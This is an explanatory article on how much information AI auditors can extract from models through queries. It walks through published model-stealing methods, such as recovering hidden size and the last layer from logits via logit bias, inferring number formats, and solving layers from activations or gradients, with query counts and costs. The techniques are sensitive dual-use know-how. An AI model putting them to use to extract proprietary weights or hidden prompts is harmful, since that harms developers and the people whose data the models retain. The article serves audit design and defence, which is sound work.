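# What auditors can extract from AI models through queries, and how audit outputs can be limited

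## What an auditor sees and what a developer keeps secret

An AI audit is an outside examination of an AI model or the company behind it. The auditor tests what the model can do or checks the company's claims about it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines audits of the most capable models as rigorous third-party verification based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". The developer, the company that trained the model and controls access to it, sells the use of the model but keeps most of its details secret, including some that the auditor needs. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an unresolved dispute in which auditors ask for more access and companies resist, citing trade secrets and privacy.

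In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating with outside bodies about auditors who would work inside the companies' offices. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks, who said both companies had sought significant control over what these auditors could publish because they feared that findings would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI replied that it did not want the right to approve whole reports and that it redacts confidential information as standard practice. Another person, who knew of past dealings with the companies, told Reuters that auditors can need information to judge a model's risk that the developer regards as crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions.

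The auditor also gains information from the tests themselves, before anyone drafts a report. A query is one input sent to the model together with whatever the model returns for it. Every answer depends on the model's inner workings, so it reveals some information about them. How much it reveals depends on which of the model's values the auditor receives.

### From text to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, so a reply of 500 tokens takes 500 runs.

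A model's architecture and weights together determine its output. The architecture is the model's design, including the number and width of its layers, the kinds of layer, and the number formats. The weights are the numbers learned in training, and a large model has billions of them. Activations are the intermediate values the model computes between input and output, and unlike the weights, they change with every text.

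The last step matters most for what follows, and Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, write it in a compact form. Let p be the input text. All the layers except the last turn p into a list of h numbers, the hidden vector g(p), and h is the model's hidden dimension. The last layer is a matrix W with one row for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary and h columns. Multiplying the two gives

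z = W · g(p)

Each of the l entries of z is a logit, the raw score of one possible next token. A function by the name of softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Many interfaces return the logarithm of this probability, the log-probability:

log P(i) = z_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The second term on the right is the same for every token, so log-probabilities are logits shifted by a common constant. For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and their log-probabilities are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Logits of 7, 6 and 5 would give the same probabilities because the differences between them are the same. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) makes the same point geometrically: softmax maps all logit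 vectors on one diagonal line to a single probability distribution. Someone who sees every log-probability for a query therefore knows every logit up to the unknown shift, which does not matter for most purposes.

The vocabulary size l is much larger than the hidden dimension h. Carlini and colleagues give the example of LLaMA, Meta's 2023 model family, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden dimensions from 4,096 to 8,192. They put the vocabulary of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from the same year, at about 100,000 tokens. In the smallest LLaMA model, W alone holds 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, which is roughly 2 percent of the model. The 32,000 logits also cannot vary independently, because W computes all of them from only 4,096 numbers.

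### What one query returns

Writers on audits usually sort access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, but they define these terms differently. Grey-box access in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes log-probabilities, logits and some activations. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it covers operating logs, the prompts in use and records of tool use, but not the model's internals, so an investigator with this kind of access might never see a logit. Ranking access by what a query returns is clearer. Goyal and colleagues do this in their experiments, starting with the output, then adding the logits, then moving inward one hidden layer at a time.

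The amounts below assume a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096.

| Level | What comes back for one query | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The tokens of the reply | One choice out of 100,000 per token, at most about 17 bits |
| Top-k log-probabilities | Log-probabilities of the k most likely tokens at each position | For k = 5, five tokens and five numbers per position |
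| Full logits | The raw score of every token in the vocabulary | 100,000 numbers per position |
| Activations | Intermediate values from one or more layers | About 4,096 numbers per layer and position |
| Gradients | How much a chosen result would change if a weight or an internal value changed slightly | Up to one number per weight, so billions |
| Weights | Nothing needs to come back: the auditor holds the file | The whole model |

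The levels are ordered by how deep they reach into the model, so activations come below logits even though they contain fewer numbers. An auditor who gets one level usually also gets the levels above it.

Text-only access varies, and it can include privileges that ordinary users lack. Charnock and colleagues list querying saved versions of the model from different points in training (checkpoints), querying a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, switching off the filters around the model, and reading its raw chain of thought, which is the text it writes before its final answer. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) report in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that OpenAI let Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, read the internal chains of thought of its o3 and o4-mini models, with limits on the rate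 and duration of access. An auditor with this kind of access receives no logits or activations but still sees text that customers do not.

The second level was once common on commercial interfaces. Until early 2024, OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for the most likely tokens, and its logit bias option let users add a chosen number to the logits of up to 300 tokens. Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial model whose interface returned full logits, and they used that level as a first step in their mathematics. After they disclosed their attack, OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. The older descriptions therefore no longer apply to those products, but they still show what an auditor could extract if a developer gave it access to the same values.

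The last two levels differ in how much control the developer keeps. An auditor can work with activations and gradients through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, and Charnock and colleagues recommend this kind of arrangement. Once the auditor has a copy of the weights, the developer can no longer count or restrict queries, or revoke access.

### What the developer has to protect

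Someone who holds a model's weights can run it without paying for it and without the filters the developer has placed around it. Gomez and colleagues sort the information that auditors may ask for by sensitivity, with organisation charts and policies at the low end and technical information, including weights, system logs, evaluation results and training procedures, at the high end. They warn that theft of weights could enable catastrophic harm.

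Design choices are less valuable than the weights but easier to leak, since a few numbers may be enough to describe them. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training method from its technical report, and Carlini and colleagues quote the two reasons usually given for such secrecy: "the competitive landscape" and "safety implications". Rivals who learn the design could skip expensive experiments, and attackers who know more about a model can attack it more easily. The hidden dimension is a minor secret of this kind, but it often correlates with the total number of weights, so it can be used to estimate the relative sizes of models.

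Someone can also copy a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, they train another model on the first one's answers or probabilities until it acquires similar abilities. Every customer receives answers, so no single answer is secret, but a large and well-chosen collection is valuable. An audit that covers many difficult tasks may produce such a collection.

Training data has more than one owner. The developer wants to protect its selection and filtering methods, which Charnock and colleagues say competitors could replicate from a detailed disclosure. But such a disclosure also helps an auditor predict what the model may have learned, for example by showing how much text on dangerous subjects got past the filters. The text often comes from people with no part in the audit. Models retain some of it in a form that users can extract, which researchers call memorisation,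 and it may include names, addresses or private correspondence. A developer can agree by contract to show an auditor its own trade secrets, but it cannot agree on behalf of a person whose letters ended up in the training data, and a confidentiality agreement between the two companies does not undo that person's exposure.

Something similar is true of hidden prompts, the instructions that a developer or business customer places before the user's text. Charnock and colleagues list the developer's own system prompt among the least sensitive things an auditor might receive. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may consider its own prompt more sensitive. Finlayson and colleagues point to a method for reconstructing hidden prompts from a model's full output probabilities, so leaving the prompt out of the answer doesn't guarantee that it stays secret.

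Audits also create new secrets. When an auditor gets past a model's safeguards, the transcript that serves as evidence for the audit also shows others how to do the same.

### Who could misuse the access

The most direct route to a leak is a dishonest employee of the auditor, who can choose queries for extraction and hide them among legitimate tests. The people who spoke to Reuters said developers fear that auditors embedded in one company would carry information to its rivals. The measures under discussion, they said, included having the developer's staff watch auditors at work and barring auditors from auditing two developers at once. An honest auditor who has worked for several companies may also pass on know-how without noticing, a risk that Charnock and colleagues raise.

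An intruder who breaks into the auditor's systems cannot choose which queries were run, but gets whatever the auditor stored. If those records contain only scores and short answers, the loss is limited. Stored logits or activations for a million prompts would let the intruder run the extraction calculations later. Limits on what the auditor may publish do not reduce this risk, which depends on what it stores.

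Several auditors might also pool their answers, so a limit that looks safe for each auditor can fail for the group. If a developer allows five auditors 10,000 queries each and they share the answers, each auditor can see 50,000 answers. Sharing is especially useful in a case that Finlayson and colleagues describe, where the expensive preparatory work for recovering a model's full outputs needs doing only once and any number of clients can then use the result.

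A competitor who reads the published report sees the least, only a few figures and examples chosen by someone else. But competitors are the hardest readers to control, because they have signed no agreement and nobody can withdraw a report once it is out. Brundage and colleagues recommend publishing a summary or redacted version and giving the full text to boards, executives and in some cases regulators. This limits what outside readers learn, but it doesn't protect against a dishonest employee who saw the material before it was redacted.

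### How an auditor differs from a paying customer

Most research on extraction assumes an attacker who buys access like any other customer. An auditor is easier to hold to account, because the developer knows who the auditor is and can ask for confidentiality agreements, background checks, temporary accounts and a log of every action. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by auditors unlikely and believe that such measures, which are routine in other industries, can probably contain the risk. They rely on analogy with those industries rather than on the record of AI audits, which is still short. Contracts also work mainly by threatening punishment, so they are more likely to deter an employee with a career to lose than an intruder.

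Auditors often receive much more than customers do, because deeper access can make an audit better. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. According to the company's statement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026), they would receive model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, among other things, according to need. OpenAI doesn't sell any of these to customers. However, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo Research for security or intellectual property reasons, and that another assessor, Transluce, sees only what OpenAI has approved in advance. Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let OpenAI request redaction of confidential information, including evidence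 behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

The findings on paying customers show what someone can extract through a narrow interface with no agreement in place. An auditor has a wider interface but stronger reasons not to abuse it, so the findings are only a starting point for estimating the risk of an audit.

### Protecting the computation and limiting its results

Technical measures can protect information both while it is being processed and when the result is released. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) calls these protections input privacy and output privacy. It belongs to the literature on structured transparency, which studies how to permit one use of information while preventing others. Input privacy is the ability to process information without seeing it. Output privacy prevents the recipient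 of a result from working backwards to learn more about what went in. The paper compares the two to a letter. The envelope provides input privacy by keeping the postal service from reading the contents. The writer provides output privacy by leaving out sensitive matters, which the envelope cannot hide from the recipient.

In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) apply the distinction between input and output privacy to audits. With input privacy, a developer can let an auditor run particular computations on a model without giving the auditor a copy. Output privacy is meant to stop the auditor from reverse engineering the model from the results. The main tool they name for output privacy is differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how far an answer can depend on any single record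 in a dataset. Differential privacy was designed for records about people, and a matrix of weights is not such a record.

A developer and an auditor could use a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. The enclave hides the auditor's test questions from the developer and the weights from the auditor, so input privacy is as strong as the enclave's security. But if the enclave returns the full logits for each question, the auditor receives W · g(p), the same numbers an ordinary interface would send, and can do the same calculations with them. Extraction through queries uses only the outputs, so preventing it requires output privacy, however secure the enclave is.

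## Recovering the hidden size and the last layer from logits

In early 2024, two research teams independently showed how to calculate part of a commercial language model from its outputs. Carlini and colleagues studied the risk to developers and possible defences, while Finlayson and colleagues focused more on how customers could use the method to check on developers. Both teams started from the formula z = W · g(p), in which the last layer, W, produces all l logits from a hidden vector, g(p), of only h numbers.

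### Counting independent logit vectors

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden dimension of two, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Each logit is the product of one row and the hidden vector, so a hidden vector (a, b) gives the logits a, b, a + b and 2a − b. Three queries might give the following:

| Hidden vector (secret) | Logits (visible) |
|---|---|
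| (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| (4, 3) | (4, 3, 7, 5) |

The third logit vector is the sum of the first two. Someone who sees only the right-hand column can work this out and can also find that every later vector is a combination of the first two. The rank of a collection of vectors is the number of independent vectors in it. Here the rank is two, the same as the hidden dimension, so all the logit vectors this model can produce lie on a plane within a four-dimensional space.

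In a real model with hidden dimension h, the logit vectors lie in an h-dimensional subspace of an l-dimensional space. Carlini and colleagues prove that the rank of the collected logit vectors can never exceed h, and that it equals h if W and the collected hidden vectors both have rank h. An auditor can therefore find h by collecting slightly more than h logit vectors, using random prompts, and computing their rank. An auditor with full logits receives one vector for every token of a reply, so ten replies of 500 tokens provide 5,000 vectors, which could be enough for a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096.

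Rounding complicates the count, because small errors make every vector slightly independent of the others. Both teams handle this with singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that finds perpendicular directions in which the data vary and measures the variation along each one as a singular value. For the three logit vectors in the table, the singular values are about 12.5, 2.9 and 0. With rounding errors, the last value would be tiny rather than zero, and the hidden dimension would be the number of values before the sharp drop. Carlini and colleagues tried this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048. They could not identify the dimension with fewer than 2,048 vectors, but with more they saw a clear drop at almost exactly 2,048.

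The researchers tested six open models and came within one of the correct hidden size for five. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, but the method found 757. In the model's default number format, its hidden vectors varied in only 757 directions. The other directions appeared when the researchers ran the model at higher precision, but the variation along them was very small. The method measures the number of dimensions a model uses, which may be slightly fewer than the number it was designed with.

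A variation on the method also reveals which type of normalisation a model uses. Most language models normalise the hidden vector, meaning that they rescale it to a standard length, just before multiplying it by W. One common version of this step, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average of the vector's entries, which removes one dimension, while the other, RMSNorm, skips this subtraction. A constant that the model adds afterwards usually hides the missing dimension, but subtracting the average logit vector from each one collected cancels the constant. If the rank then falls by one, the model uses LayerNorm. Carlini and colleagues found this drop in two commercial OpenAI models, ada and babbage.

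### From the subspace to the matrix

The same decomposition also gives an approximate copy of the last layer. Let Q be the matrix with one column of logits for each query. Singular value decomposition writes it as

Q = U · Σ · Vᵀ

The columns of U are the perpendicular directions, Σ contains the singular values, and Vᵀ records how the directions combine to form each column of Q. If only the first h directions are kept, U · Σ has l rows and h columns, like W. Carlini and colleagues prove that

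U · Σ = W · G

where G is an unknown matrix with h rows and h columns.

The four-token example shows why G stays unknown. An observer could use the first two logit vectors as the columns of a new matrix, with rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5). This is not W, but with the hidden vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) it produces exactly the logits in the table. In general,

(W · G) · (G⁻¹ · g(p)) = W · g(p)

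so any invertible G can be cancelled by a matching change to the hidden vectors. The observer sees only the product and cannot tell the two versions apart.

Carlini and colleagues show how to alter the weights of the layers below W so that they produce the changed hidden vectors. In models with normalisation, their proof works only when G is an orthogonal matrix, one that rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. Exact recovery of W from logits is therefore impossible in the usual architectures, but an observer might in principle reduce the uncertainty from h² unknown numbers to about h²/2. Companies also often store weights in only 4 or 8 bits, and perhaps only one G would yield weights that fit such a coarse format, but finding it is a computationally hard problem in general.

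To check their results on open models, the researchers calculated the G that gave the closest match to the true W and measured the remaining difference. The typical error per weight was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with about 0.02 for a randomly initialised matrix.

### Rebuilding logits from a narrower interface

Commercial interfaces did not return full logits, but OpenAI's top-5 access and logit bias were enough to reconstruct them. For a given prompt, the attacker first notes the most likely token and uses it as a reference, R. They then add a large bias B to four other tokens, which brings all four into the top five alongside R. The five log-probabilities contain the same normalising term, so it disappears when one is subtracted from another:

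z_i − z_R = log P(i) − log P(R) − B

For example, if token i has a log-probability of −1.2 with a bias of 20, and R has −9.2, then the original logit of i was 12 below that of R. The attacker repeats this for the rest of the vocabulary, four tokens at a time.

For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, recovering one full logit vector takes 25,000 queries. Recovering the subspace of a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 requires full logit vectors for 4,096 prompts, or about 102 million queries. Finding only the hidden dimension takes about 4.2 million queries, because logits for slightly more than 4,096 tokens per prompt are enough.

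Finlayson and colleagues also found that OpenAI's interface could return slightly different probabilities for the same query, possibly because several copies of the model were running on different hardware. They solved this by leaving a second token unbiased and using the gap between the two unbiased tokens to identify which copy had produced each result. Assuming four copies, they estimated that the cost of recovering the subspace of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would rise from $512 to $2,724. Once the subspace is recovered, an attacker can work out the full output for any new prompt from about h of its values, which takes roughly 800 queries instead of at least 20,000.

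The attack also works without log-probabilities if the interface still accepts logit bias. At temperature 0, where the software always chooses the most likely token, the attacker searches for the smallest bias on token i that makes it replace R as the output. That bias equals the gap between the two tokens' logits. Each query can halve the range in which the gap may lie, so narrowing it from 100 to 0.01 takes 14 queries.

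Carlini and colleagues found a faster method that biases many tokens at once. If the model returns token k, its logit plus its bias must be at least as high as the same sum for every other token, so one answer narrows the possible range of many logits. This took 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many as the top-5 method. An answer that names one of 300 biased tokens carries at most about 8 bits of information, and from this they calculated the minimum number of queries that any method relying on such answers would need. Their method used less than twice that minimum.

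Even a very small bias can be enough if the interface shows the log-probability of the top token. Lowering the logit of another token by 1 raises the top token's probability slightly, and the size of the increase reveals the other token's probability. This takes one query per token but gives less precise results. These methods fail if the interface doesn't offer logit bias, and Finlayson and colleagues knew of no other way to recover full outputs.

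### What the attacks found in 2024

The results on commercial models are historical. Carlini and colleagues tested five OpenAI models that were available on 1 January 2024. OpenAI gave permission in advance and confirmed that all five recovered hidden dimensions were correct.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of W, up to G |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
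| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | about $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | about $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | about $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI asked the team not to publish the hidden dimensions of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models. The researchers extracted the matrices of ada and babbage only, and deleted the data afterwards. For the other three models, they only estimated the cost of extraction.

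Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from another version of the model and found that the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They nevertheless guessed that the hidden dimension was 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two. They attributed the gap to errors in their own code or OpenAI's. A corrupted output can fall outside the model's subspace and add a false dimension. With 504 corrupted outputs, a model with 4,096 dimensions would appear to have 4,600.

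This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Developers do not always choose powers of two. For example, babbage-002 has 1,536 dimensions, and some LLaMA models have 5,120 or 6,656. The measured drop is better evidence for an upper limit of about 4,650 than for exactly 4,096. The team also inferred that the model probably had around 7 billion active weights, since most known models of that width do. They warned that the total could be much higher if the model used a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the weights in each calculation.

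Customers can no longer repeat these experiments on the leading models. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) reports that by autumn 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave access to log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models and through workarounds. An auditor with full logits could still repeat the experiments, without workarounds and with far fewer queries.

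### The number format behind the logits

Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* that 20 log-probabilities from a single query are usually enough to reveal the number format in which a model stores its logits. FP32 uses 32 bits per number, while BF16 uses 16 and is less precise, so its values are further apart. In BF16, for example, the next number after 1 is about 1.008.

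If a model stores its logits in BF16, they all lie on this grid. Converting them to log-probabilities subtracts the same constant from each, and because the constant is not on the grid, this hides the pattern. But the first logit must be one of the 65,536 values that BF16 can represent, so the constant has at most that many candidates. The method checks whether any candidate puts all 20 values back on the grid. In an example from the team's longer write-up, *precision extraction*, the first three log-probabilities are about −1.0124, −2.3718 and −2.8288. Adding 3.1374 to each gives 2.125, 0.765625 and 0.30859375, which BF16 can represent exactly. If no coarser format fits, the method reports FP32.

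The researchers concluded that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used FP32 logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16. They could not verify these results independently, and the results apply only to the logits, since other parts of a model may use different formats. The method sometimes confuses two 8-bit formats, and a developer can defeat it by adding random noise or by doing any 32-bit arithmetic on the logits before the final step. The researchers considered the leak minor and published the method partly because current frontier models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic no longer showed log-probabilities.

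### The ellipse inside the subspace

Normalisation puts a second constraint on the outputs. If all hidden vectors have the same length, they lie on a sphere, and multiplying by W stretches the sphere into an ellipse with as many dimensions as the subspace. Let x be the position of an output within the subspace, written as h numbers. For a model with RMSNorm and no added constant, every output satisfies

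xᵀ · A · x = 1

where A is a symmetric matrix that describes the ellipse. Knowing A would reduce the unknown G to an orthogonal matrix. Each output provides one linear equation for the entries of A, so the number of outputs needed grows with h². At a hidden dimension of 4,096, it takes about 8.4 million outputs, compared with slightly more than 4,096 to find the subspace.

When an interface shows only a few log-probabilities at a time, each output takes many queries. Finlayson and colleagues calculated that the total grows slightly faster than h³. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, they put the cost at about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, assuming the latter had 4,650 dimensions. For a 70-billion-weight model at GPT-4-turbo prices, the cost would be more than $16 million.

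The calculation is an even bigger obstacle because its running time grows as h⁶, so doubling the hidden dimension makes it take 64 times as long. The team accurately recovered the ellipse of a very small model with 64 dimensions. They then timed the calculation at up to 256 dimensions and extrapolated to thousands of years for a typical 70-billion-weight model, though they warned against taking the figure too seriously. An auditor with full logits would avoid most of the query cost, since about 17,000 replies of 500 tokens would provide 8.4 million outputs, but the calculation would remain the main barrier.

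*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) describes the subspace and the ellipse as a single system of linear and quadratic equations. It confirms that no analysis of logits can determine the remaining orthogonal matrix, but it does not add a new attack on the last layer. Khilar also added noise to the logits of a small artificial model with 64 dimensions. The hidden dimension was still recoverable at every noise level tested, even when the noise was as large as the logits, but the error in W grew in proportion to the noise. Different weights below the last layer can produce identical outputs, which limits what this approach can recover there.

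### Identifying a model and detecting changes

An auditor can also use the subspace that contains a model's logits to identify the model. In the four-token example, the third logit is always the sum of the first two, and the fourth is twice the first minus the second. A vector such as (2, 2, 5, 2) breaks the first rule, so that model cannot have produced it. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on saved versions of Pythia-70M from different points in training. An output from one version fitted that version's subspace but not the subspaces of the versions immediately before and after it.

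They call the subspace the model's image, and propose comparing it over time to find out what a developer has changed:

| Observed change | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Neither the logits nor the image | No update |
| The logits but not the image | A new hidden prompt, or further training that left W alone |
| The image, by a low-rank difference | An update with LoRA, a cheap training method that adds a low-rank matrix to the weights |
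| The image, without such a pattern | Further training of the whole model |

The third row is only a proposal, because the paper gives no efficient way to find the low-rank difference. The image could also show that a company is selling access to someone else's open model in breach of its licence. But a match is much more informative than a mismatch, since a company can change the image by training the model slightly further.

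Auditors can detect changes to a model more cheaply if they don't need to know the cause. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) addresses the problem that customers cannot check whether a provider has changed a model it promised to keep fixed. The method is to request one token of output at a time and run a simple statistical test on each token's average log-probability. Averaging is necessary because the values often vary between identical queries. The test can detect a single step of further training. An auditor could use it to check whether the model on sale is still the one they examined.

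Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2024 that benefits like these outweighed the harm to developers. Customers would have more reason to trust a provider if they could detect unannounced changes. A competitor could not improve its own model just by learning a hidden dimension. Full outputs might help someone copy a model or reconstruct a hidden prompt, but both threats already existed and the new method only made them cheaper. Carlini and colleagues also saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, though they thought it might help with other attacks. Neither paper measured how much it would help. The argument for openness is stronger for the hidden dimension than for full outputs, where the lower cost could make a known attack practical.

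The subspace is also weak proof of identity, since anyone who has extracted it can invent new outputs that lie within it. The ellipse is much harder to forge, because there is no known way to produce new points on it without first doing the demanding calculation. Finlayson and colleagues therefore suggest that a developer give the ellipse to a trusted third party, who could later check whether the model produced a disputed output. Someone could still assemble genuine outputs into a false conversation, and the check requires access to log-probabilities.

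*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas et al., 2026) presents a method that needs only the order of the tokens from most to least likely. In the four-token example, the first logit is always halfway between the second and the fourth, so the first token must rank between those two. This leaves only 8 of the 24 possible orders. The paper shows that large models are similarly limited to a tiny fraction of all rankings. After a single training step, Pythia-70M could not produce any of the 100 full rankings collected from the earlier version.

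Finding a matrix that fits a given set of rankings is provably at least as hard as any problem in NP, a large class of problems for which no known method solves all of them efficiently. This is a worst-case result about forging the matrix. Whether someone could forge an individual ranking without the matrix remains an open question.

Full rankings still leak information about the model. Applying singular value decomposition to the tokens' ranks instead of their logits revealed the hidden dimension of Pythia-70M and gave an approximate version of its last layer, though one too rough to forge the signature. Showing only the top of the ranking reduces the leak. For Pythia-70M, showing between about 370 and 16,000 tokens was enough to distinguish it from a closely related model, while any last layer recovered from them was no more accurate than the related model's own last layer would be as an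 approximation. As a cautious setting, the researchers suggest showing as many tokens as the model has hidden dimensions, which protects the weights but discloses the hidden dimension. A model with 4,096 hidden dimensions would then show 4,096 ranked tokens per position, far more than the 5 or 20 that commercial interfaces used to return.

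## Recovering deeper layers from activations, gradients and repeated queries

Logits alone cannot determine the last layer exactly, because the hidden vectors that enter it are secret. An auditor who can read activations sees those vectors. With 4,096 independent hidden vectors and the matching logits, the auditor can solve linear equations for W itself, free of the unknown matrix G. The same calculation works on matrices deeper in the model.

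### Solving a layer from its inputs and outputs

A linear layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights and often adds a fixed vector b, the bias:

y = W · x + b

Suppose a layer has two inputs, and one of its outputs has the weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 3. The input (0, 0) gives 3, which is the bias. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) give 5 and 2, and subtracting the bias from these results gives the weights. Three pairs of inputs and outputs are enough to find the three unknowns, and the same three inputs work for all the layer's other outputs.

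In a layer with 4,096 inputs, each output depends on 4,096 weights and one bias, so 4,097 input-output pairs determine the whole layer, apart from rounding. This requires that no input vector, with a 1 appended for the bias, is a linear combination of the others. An auditor receives one pair per token, so nine texts of 500 tokens could be enough. Real activations may not vary in every direction. In GPT-2 Small, for example, the hidden vectors varied in only 757 of 768 directions. The weights along the missing directions would remain unknown, but they would have almost no effect on similar texts.

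The method works only if the auditor sees the vector that enters a matrix and the vector that leaves it, before any other operation changes either. Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Many recent models use a gated feed-forward part, which Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, write as

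y = W_o · (σ(W_g · x) ⊙ (W_u · x))

Here σ is a smooth function applied to each number, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. To solve for all three matrices, the auditor needs x, W_g · x, W_u · x, the product that enters W_o, and y. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, x has 1,024 entries and the product has 3,072. About 3,072 suitable token positions would therefore determine all 9.4 million weights in one feed-forward part, and the same texts would also work for every other block.

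An interface might show only the values that pass from one block to the next. Leaving out normalisation, a typical block computes

output = x + a(x) + f(x + a(x))

where a is the attention part and f the feed-forward part. The auditor can subtract x but cannot tell how much of the rest came from a and how much from f, and the equations are no longer linear in the weights. Training an imitation block on these values might reproduce its behaviour, but a good fit would not prove that the weights were correct.

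### Why gradients reveal more than outputs

Some explanations of a model's decisions show gradients directly, for example as a map of the pixels where a small change would most affect an image's classification. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) showed that such explanations quickly reveal the model. For a linear model f(x) = w · x, the gradient with respect to x is w, so a single query returns all the weights. If the model has d inputs and returns only its output, recovering the weights takes d queries.

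This also applies to the last layer of a language model. The gradient of one token's logit with respect to the hidden vector is that token's row of W, with no unknown G.

Milli and colleagues then analysed a network with d inputs and one layer of h hidden units:

f(x) = Σ_i w_i · max(A_i · x, 0)

The ReLU function, max(u, 0), replaces negative numbers with zero, so each unit outputs zero on one side of a flat boundary and is active on the other. The gradient is constant between boundaries and jumps by w_i · A_i or its negative at the boundary of unit i. The algorithm picks a random line through the input space, finds each jump along it by binary search, and subtracts the gradient on one side from the gradient on the other. After finding all h jumps, it solves 2h linear equations to determine the signs.

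The number of queries grows as h log h and doesn't depend on d. With outputs alone, the algorithm has to estimate each gradient from many nearby points, and the number grows as dh log h. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, gradients would reduce the number of queries by a factor of roughly 784. The proof covers only this two-layer design and requires the rows A_i to be linearly independent. In experiments on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match the gradients, which reduced the number of queries by orders of magnitude.

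Gradients inside a model reveal as much as activations do. In any linear layer, the gradient at the input equals the transposed weight matrix times the gradient at the output. An auditor who receives both gradients can solve for the weights as before, so withholding activations does little to protect the weights if the interface returns these gradients.

### Small networks from outputs and labels

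Attackers can also find the boundaries of a ReLU network without seeing gradients or activations. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov demonstrated this in 2020 on small networks of the size used to classify MNIST digits. Their attack tries inputs along a line until the slope of the output changes, which means a unit has switched on or off. It then measures the slopes on both sides in every input direction, and the differences give the unit's weights up to a common factor. A separate step determines the sign of that factor.

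Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can compute what it passes to the second and repeat the procedure there. A deeper layer's boundaries are bent in the space of the model's inputs but flat in the space of the previous layer's outputs. The 2020 method needed exponential time to find the signs. According to Shi and Fu, Canales-Martínez and colleagues reduced this to polynomial time in 2024 and extracted a network with 1.2 million weights. Milli and colleagues note that if each query returns a single number, the attacker needs at least on the order of dh queries, where d is the number of inputs and h the number of hidden units. For 784 inputs and 128 hidden units, that is about 100,000 queries.

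Later attacks use only the predicted label, such as "cat" or "dog". A label from K classes carries at most log₂ K bits, or about 3.3 bits for ten classes (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026, *Extraction meets Distillation*). The attacker starts with two inputs that have different labels and repeatedly halves the distance between them until they reach the decision boundary, where the label changes. This boundary is flat except where a hidden unit switches on or off, which makes it bend. From several bends caused by the same unit, the attacker can recover that unit's weights up to a constant factor.

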